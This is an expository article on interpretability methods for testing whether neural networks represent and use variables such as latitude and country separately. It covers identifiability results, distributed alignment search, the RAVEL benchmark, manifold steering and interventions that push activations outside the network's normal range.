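Scores can also disagree when the codes come from trained models, as *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found when it applied five of them to the same models. On dSprites, the β-VAE had the best DCI disentanglement and completeness, but an ordinary VAE came close to it in informativeness. This suggests that the β-VAE's penalty mostly rearranges information without adding any.

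### What data alone cannot settle

Training without labels may not reveal which variables generated the data, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved this for independent continuous variables in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Any two or more such variables can all be mixed together in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution. The simplest case is a standard Gaussian, which looks the same after any rotation. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces exactly the same data, so it is impossible to tell from the data which version is right. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

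This problem also arises with a quantity and a category. Let t be uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of a two-way category c. Define t′ as t when c = 0 and 1 − t when c = 1. Then t′ is also uniform and independent of c, so a model with slots for t′ and c fits the data as well as one with slots for t and c. But t′ falls as t rises when c = 1, so in the model with t′, a readout of t fitted on c = 0 would have an R² of −3 on c = 1, as in case D.

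The discrete slot can also fail to match the true category. Suppose c′ equals c when t is below 0.5 and the opposite category otherwise. Then c′ is still a fair coin flip independent of t, so t and c′ also have the right distribution, but c′ matches the true category only half the time. A model is less likely to learn this alternative in practice, because the decoder would have to jump at t = 0.5 and networks tend to learn smooth functions. The reversed scale requires no jump, because the decoder can use a different smooth function for each category.

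Stronger assumptions can rule out many of these alternatives. *Identifiability of Deep Generative Models without Auxiliary Information* (Kivva et al., 2022) considers models in which each category has its own Gaussian distribution of continuous codes, and a piecewise linear decoder turns codes into data. If different codes always produce different data, the data determine the categories up to their names, and the continuous code up to one affine transformation (a linear map, such as a rotation or stretch, plus a shift). Because the same transformation applies to every category, it can't reverse the scale in only one of them. If the continuous variables are also independent within each category and their variances change enough between categories, only the variables' order, scales and zero points remain unknown.

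These guarantees are enough for a linear probe, because an invertible affine transformation changes the weights of a readout but not how well it can predict. However, they depend on the prior being correct. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) lists other conditions for discrete variables, such as several observed variables that each depend on only one hidden variable. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) notes that most existing results restrict the distribution of the hidden variables. Latitudes within a country are not Gaussian, because its borders cut them off. An unlabelled dataset also would not show that a model had reversed them.

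## Does the network use the two variables separately?

To find out whether a network uses latitude, we have to change the latitude inside it and see whether its answers change. This is easy with a slot in a generative model, because anyone can change its value and look at the resulting picture. Probes, clusters and variance shares only describe a representation as it stands, and a variable can be readable there without affecting the output, as task progress was in the robot network π0.5. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, accept that this applies even to directions they fitted to the model's own answers. A direction can predict which birth year the model will give without influencing that answer, because the model may compute it from a copy of the information elsewhere.

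### The two-by-two test

Suppose the two variables are latitude and country. Punta Arenas is at 53° south in Chile, and Salta is at 25° south in Argentina. We run a language model on the name "Punta Arenas" twice, changing the latitude in its representation to Salta's the first time and the country the second time. After each change, we ask the model for both the latitude and the country.

| Edit to "Punta Arenas" | Answer about latitude | Answer about country |
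| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53° south | Chile |
| Latitude taken from Salta | 25° south | Chile |
| Country taken from Salta | 53° south | Argentina |

The answers that should stay the same matter as much as those that should change. An edit that replaced the whole representation of Punta Arenas with that of Salta would also give 25° south, so a researcher who asked only about latitude would count it as a success, even though the country had changed from Chile to Argentina.

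The two cities should be in different countries. If both were in Chile, the country answer would stay the same even if the edit was crude. The combinations that the edits create should also be possible. There are Chilean towns near 25° south and Argentine towns near 53° south. But no Norwegian town lies on the equator, so it isn't clear what a network should answer about one. Heinzerling and Inui had this problem when they changed a person's birth year. The model's answer for the death year changed too, which could be a fault in the edit or a sensible inference.

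### Swapping part of a representation

This test has to give a variable a new value, not just delete it as linear erasure does. The usual tool is activation patching, which replaces some of the network's activations during a run. In an interchange intervention, the replacements are the activations of the same part of the network on a second input, called the source.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose a model computes 17 + 25, and some part of it represents whether to carry a one. If we replace that part's value with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

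A variable rarely has its own activations, so the swap usually has to take place in a subspace. Let h be the representation of Punta Arenas and s that of Salta, and let the rows of a matrix R be k perpendicular directions of length 1. The edited representation is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh),

which matches Salta within the subspace and Punta Arenas everywhere else. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns R. It runs many swaps, measures how much probability the network gives to the source's answer, and adjusts R to raise it while leaving the network's own weights alone.

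In toy case A, with latitude in degrees and Argentina as category 1, Punta Arenas is (−53, 0, 0) and Salta is (−25, 1, 0). Replacing Punta Arenas's first value with Salta's gives (−25, 0, 0), a Chilean town at 25° south. In case D, Salta is (0, −25, 1), and replacing Punta Arenas's first two values with Salta's gives (0, −25, 0). If later layers compute latitude by adding those two values, the answer is 25° south and the test succeeds. If they use only the country's own scale, which for Chile is now 0, the answer is the equator. So the test can succeed even when the representation has a separate scale for each category, provided that later layers combine the scales.

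### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that comes close to the two-by-two test for cities. Each city has two numeric attributes, latitude and longitude, and four categorical ones: country, continent, language and time zone. For each attribute, a method has to find a subspace to swap. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the attribute to the source city's value, within 2 degrees for numbers. The Iso score is the share of answers about the other attributes that stay the same, averaged over those attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two.

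The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on cities not used to train the methods. Ordinary DAS trains a subspace only to produce the intended change. Huang and colleagues' multi-task version also trains the subspace to leave the other answers unchanged.

| Attribute | Kind | DAS: Cause / Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause / Iso |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latitude | Quantity | 63% / 53% | 48% / 91% |
| Longitude | Quantity | 57% / 50% | 46% / 93% |
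| Country | Category | 84% / 30% | 66% / 83% |
| Continent | Category | 86% / 67% | 69% / 92% |
| Language | Category | 74% / 36% | 52% / 86% |
| Time zone | Category | 74% / 71% | 62% / 93% |

Swapping the subspace found by ordinary DAS changed the country 84% of the time, but it also changed 70% of the answers about other attributes. Multi-task training prevented most of these unintended changes, though fewer of the intended ones succeeded. The average Disentangle score for cities was 73 with multi-task training and 62 with ordinary DAS. Sparse autoencoder features scored 53, barely higher than the roughly 50 that an edit with no effect would score. Swapping the autoencoder's latitude features changed the latitude only 17% of the time.

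No method could separate country from language or latitude from longitude, and each of these pairs consists of two variables of the same kind. Latitude and country were easier to separate. The 91% for latitude is an average over five other attributes, so the country answer must have stayed the same in at least 57% of latitude swaps, even if every failure involved the country. The same calculation for country swaps guarantees only that latitude stayed the same in about 14% of them. There is therefore better evidence that latitude can be changed in Llama-2-7B without changing country than there is for the reverse.

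Huang and colleagues also tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions. For most attributes, 512 or 2,048 dimensions worked best, and a subspace of that size can hold much more than one scale.

Later methods score higher. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and chooses which words to edit and which subspace to swap. HyperDAS had the best results on RAVEL at the time, using Llama 3 8B and a 128-dimensional subspace. *MIB* compared methods on further tasks and again found that DAS did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on *MIB*, in which methods that transform the activations nonlinearly before swapping improved substantially on earlier results.

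A more flexible method can score higher without giving better evidence about the network. Sun and colleagues warn that a powerful method may inject new information into the model instead of finding what is there. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. Testing on new cities helps, because a method that has only memorised answers should fail there.

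### Moving a quantity by a chosen amount

A successful swap shows that the network can use Salta's latitude in place of Punta Arenas's. A network with a fine enough set of regional categories could pass the same test, so the swap doesn't show that the values in between are meaningful. To show that the network uses latitude as a continuous quantity, we also need to edit it by different amounts and check that larger edits produce larger changes in the answer.

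Heinzerling and Inui ran this test on Llama 2 13B. For each of several numeric properties, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and found the directions along which the activations varied most closely with the model's answers. They then shifted the activations for 100 new entities along those directions in 80 steps. Along one birth-year direction, the model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, rose through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012. Answers for other properties changed much less smoothly. The first step along the population direction raised the answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 people to 10 million, and further steps raised it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world.

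Across the new entities, the rank correlation between step and answer was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was by far the hardest of the six main properties to predict, with an R² of 0.43, while longitude had an R² of at least 0.79. A probe's score therefore poorly predicted how well the edit would work.

The edits had large side effects. The average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others, compared with 0.65 and 0.53 in the smaller Llama 2 7B. Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so a steady drift of a few years counts as much as one of centuries. The measurements of side effects cover only numeric properties. Nobody tested whether changing Popper's birth year changed his nationality, so half of the two-by-two test is missing.

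Some of the roughness may come from moving in a straight line between values that lie on a curve. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from where any day is represented.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared moving a model's activations in a straight line with moving them along a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model normally gives each day. Then they moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, using each route, and measured how far the outputs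 were from the second curve. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when they are identical.

| Task | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line | R² of recovered path | R² of straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
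| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, moving along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to normal than moving along the straight line. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but on the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Around the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words became more likely than any word of the right kind.

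We should partly expect this, because the curve passes through averages of real activations, and putting those averages back into the network should give fairly normal outputs. The edits were also made at layer 28 of 32, where the representation is already close to the output. The last two columns show a more demanding test. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a normal-looking sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve in the search. The resulting paths followed that curve much more closely than straight lines did, though the match was weaker for ages.

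Two of their language-model experiments had two variables. One arranged arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid, and the other arranged them on a cylinder. The model learned the layout from text made of random walks through the words. On the grid, moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted row and left the column nearly unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. This is a two-by-two test in which both variables are quantities. For latitude and country, the researcher would have to fit a separate latitude curve in each of several countries and check whether the curves have the same shape.

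In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found that moving a representation in a straight line to change one variable also changed another. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match the distribution's mean and standard deviation. As the mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the model's representations lay on a curve. Halfway along the straight line between the ends of this curve, the predictions were centred near 500, as intended, but their spread was far too large. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

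A wide spread can be normal. When the numbers in the text suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's own predictions widened for about 300 tokens. The straight step is a problem because it changes the spread as well as the mean. Probing would not have revealed this, since linear classifiers told the different means apart with 87 to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. Sarfati and colleagues also found that they couldn't rebuild the surface for both variables by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread, so the two variables interact in the sense used earlier.

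### Does an edit learned in one category work in others?

An edit can also be tested on a held-out category. For example, we could learn a latitude subspace from swaps between Chilean cities and then use it, unchanged, on Norwegian ones. There seems to be no such study of latitude, but Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ran the equivalent test for kinds of context in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*.

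In their texts, an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, in someone's beliefs, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. They used DAS to learn a subspace of rank 8 (eight dimensions) that switched which colour the model gave for one kind of context, then applied it to the others. As a baseline, they used random subspaces of the same rank, which produced the switch in 28 to 38% of cases. Their transfer index puts the results on a scale from that baseline to the success rate in the original context:

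(success in the new context − success of a random subspace) / (success in the original context − success of a random subspace).

| Model | Original context | New contexts | Transfer index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

Steele and colleagues set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. Pythia is well above it, but for Qwen and Falcon3 the range over three training runs includes values below it. Rank 4 worked about as well as rank 8, so the result doesn't depend on a large subspace. However, as in tests of erasure, random directions are an easy baseline to beat, and random subspaces drawn from the leading principal components would be a harder one.

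The baseline matters even more for edits built by hand. In a separate test on Qwen, swapping along the difference between the average activations for the two contexts gave the intended colour 58% of the time, the same rate as swapping along a random direction. A learned direction reached 88%, and a learned subspace of rank 4 reached 100%.

In another experiment, they gave Qwen a rule that sorts objects by colour, with blue or green ones going to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. Editing a subspace trained to change the reported colour always changed that colour but never the recipient. Editing a subspace trained to change the recipient always changed the recipient, and changed the reported colour 32% of the time. In Falcon3, though, editing the colour subspace also changed the recipient 49% of the time. So an edit that changes a model's answer to "What is the latitude of Oslo?" might not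 change its answer to "Is Oslo north of Rome?", and any claim about how the network uses a variable should be tested on both kinds of question.

### Edits that leave the network's normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps readily create activations that no input produces. Suppose the representations of one class fill a disc of radius r around its centre. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. The only shape that avoids this is a box lined up with the axes being swapped. For latitude and country, that would require every country to cover the same latitudes. Grant and colleagues also found the effect in real networks when they used DAS, sparse autoencoders, and edits that add the difference between two averages.

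Such a departure can be harmless. In the shifted version of case A, the representation is (t + c/2, c, 0), where t runs from 0 to 1. A one-dimensional swap must use the direction (1, −½, 0) to set t correctly for every pair of categories. This also moves the category activation by up to 0.4, to values that no input produces. Both answers are still right if the network only uses whether that activation exceeds 0.5, but a later layer that depends on its exact value could produce errors.

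Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which the departure produces a misleading result. Adding the average difference between two classes makes the network classify members of class B as class A, as intended. But for one of the two kinds of B, this happens only because the edit activates a unit that is inactive for every real member of A, so the correct output is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A. In an extended version, the same edit makes the network choose a third class when a context signal exceeds 0.75, although the signal would normally have to reach at least 1 to have that effect. Tests in other contexts would not detect this change.

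A partial remedy is to train the subspace so that edited representations stay close to the average of real ones with the same values. Grant and colleagues tried this on artificial data with one variable that had two values and another that had five, much like a category and a coarse quantity. The distance between edited and real representations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, accuracy was above 99% with or without this training, and the edits worked better on groups of classes left out of training. They warn that reducing this distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

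Swapping a learned subspace can also change the answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated for DAS. Suppose a layer has one activation that equals the latitude but that later layers ignore, and another that is 0 for every city but would add twice its value to the latitude answer if it were nonzero. The network gets the latitude from somewhere else. If we swap along the diagonal between these two activations, half of the difference in latitude ends up in the second one, and the answer changes to exactly the source city's latitude. The swap succeeds even though the network was using neither activation. Swapping each one separately would reveal this, because neither swap would change the answer.

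An edit can also fail even though the network uses the variable. The network may use the information at another layer or another word. Huang and colleagues edited only the last token of each name, and the Iso score for the country subspace still depended on the layer, rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Later layers can compensate for a change, which is why Heinzerling and Inui edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once. The step may be too small, since small changes to a network's activations often have little effect. Cacioli's edits at the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers may have weakened in later layers for a similar reason. A null result is therefore informative only if the same procedure, with the same layers and step size, works for another variable that the network is known to use.
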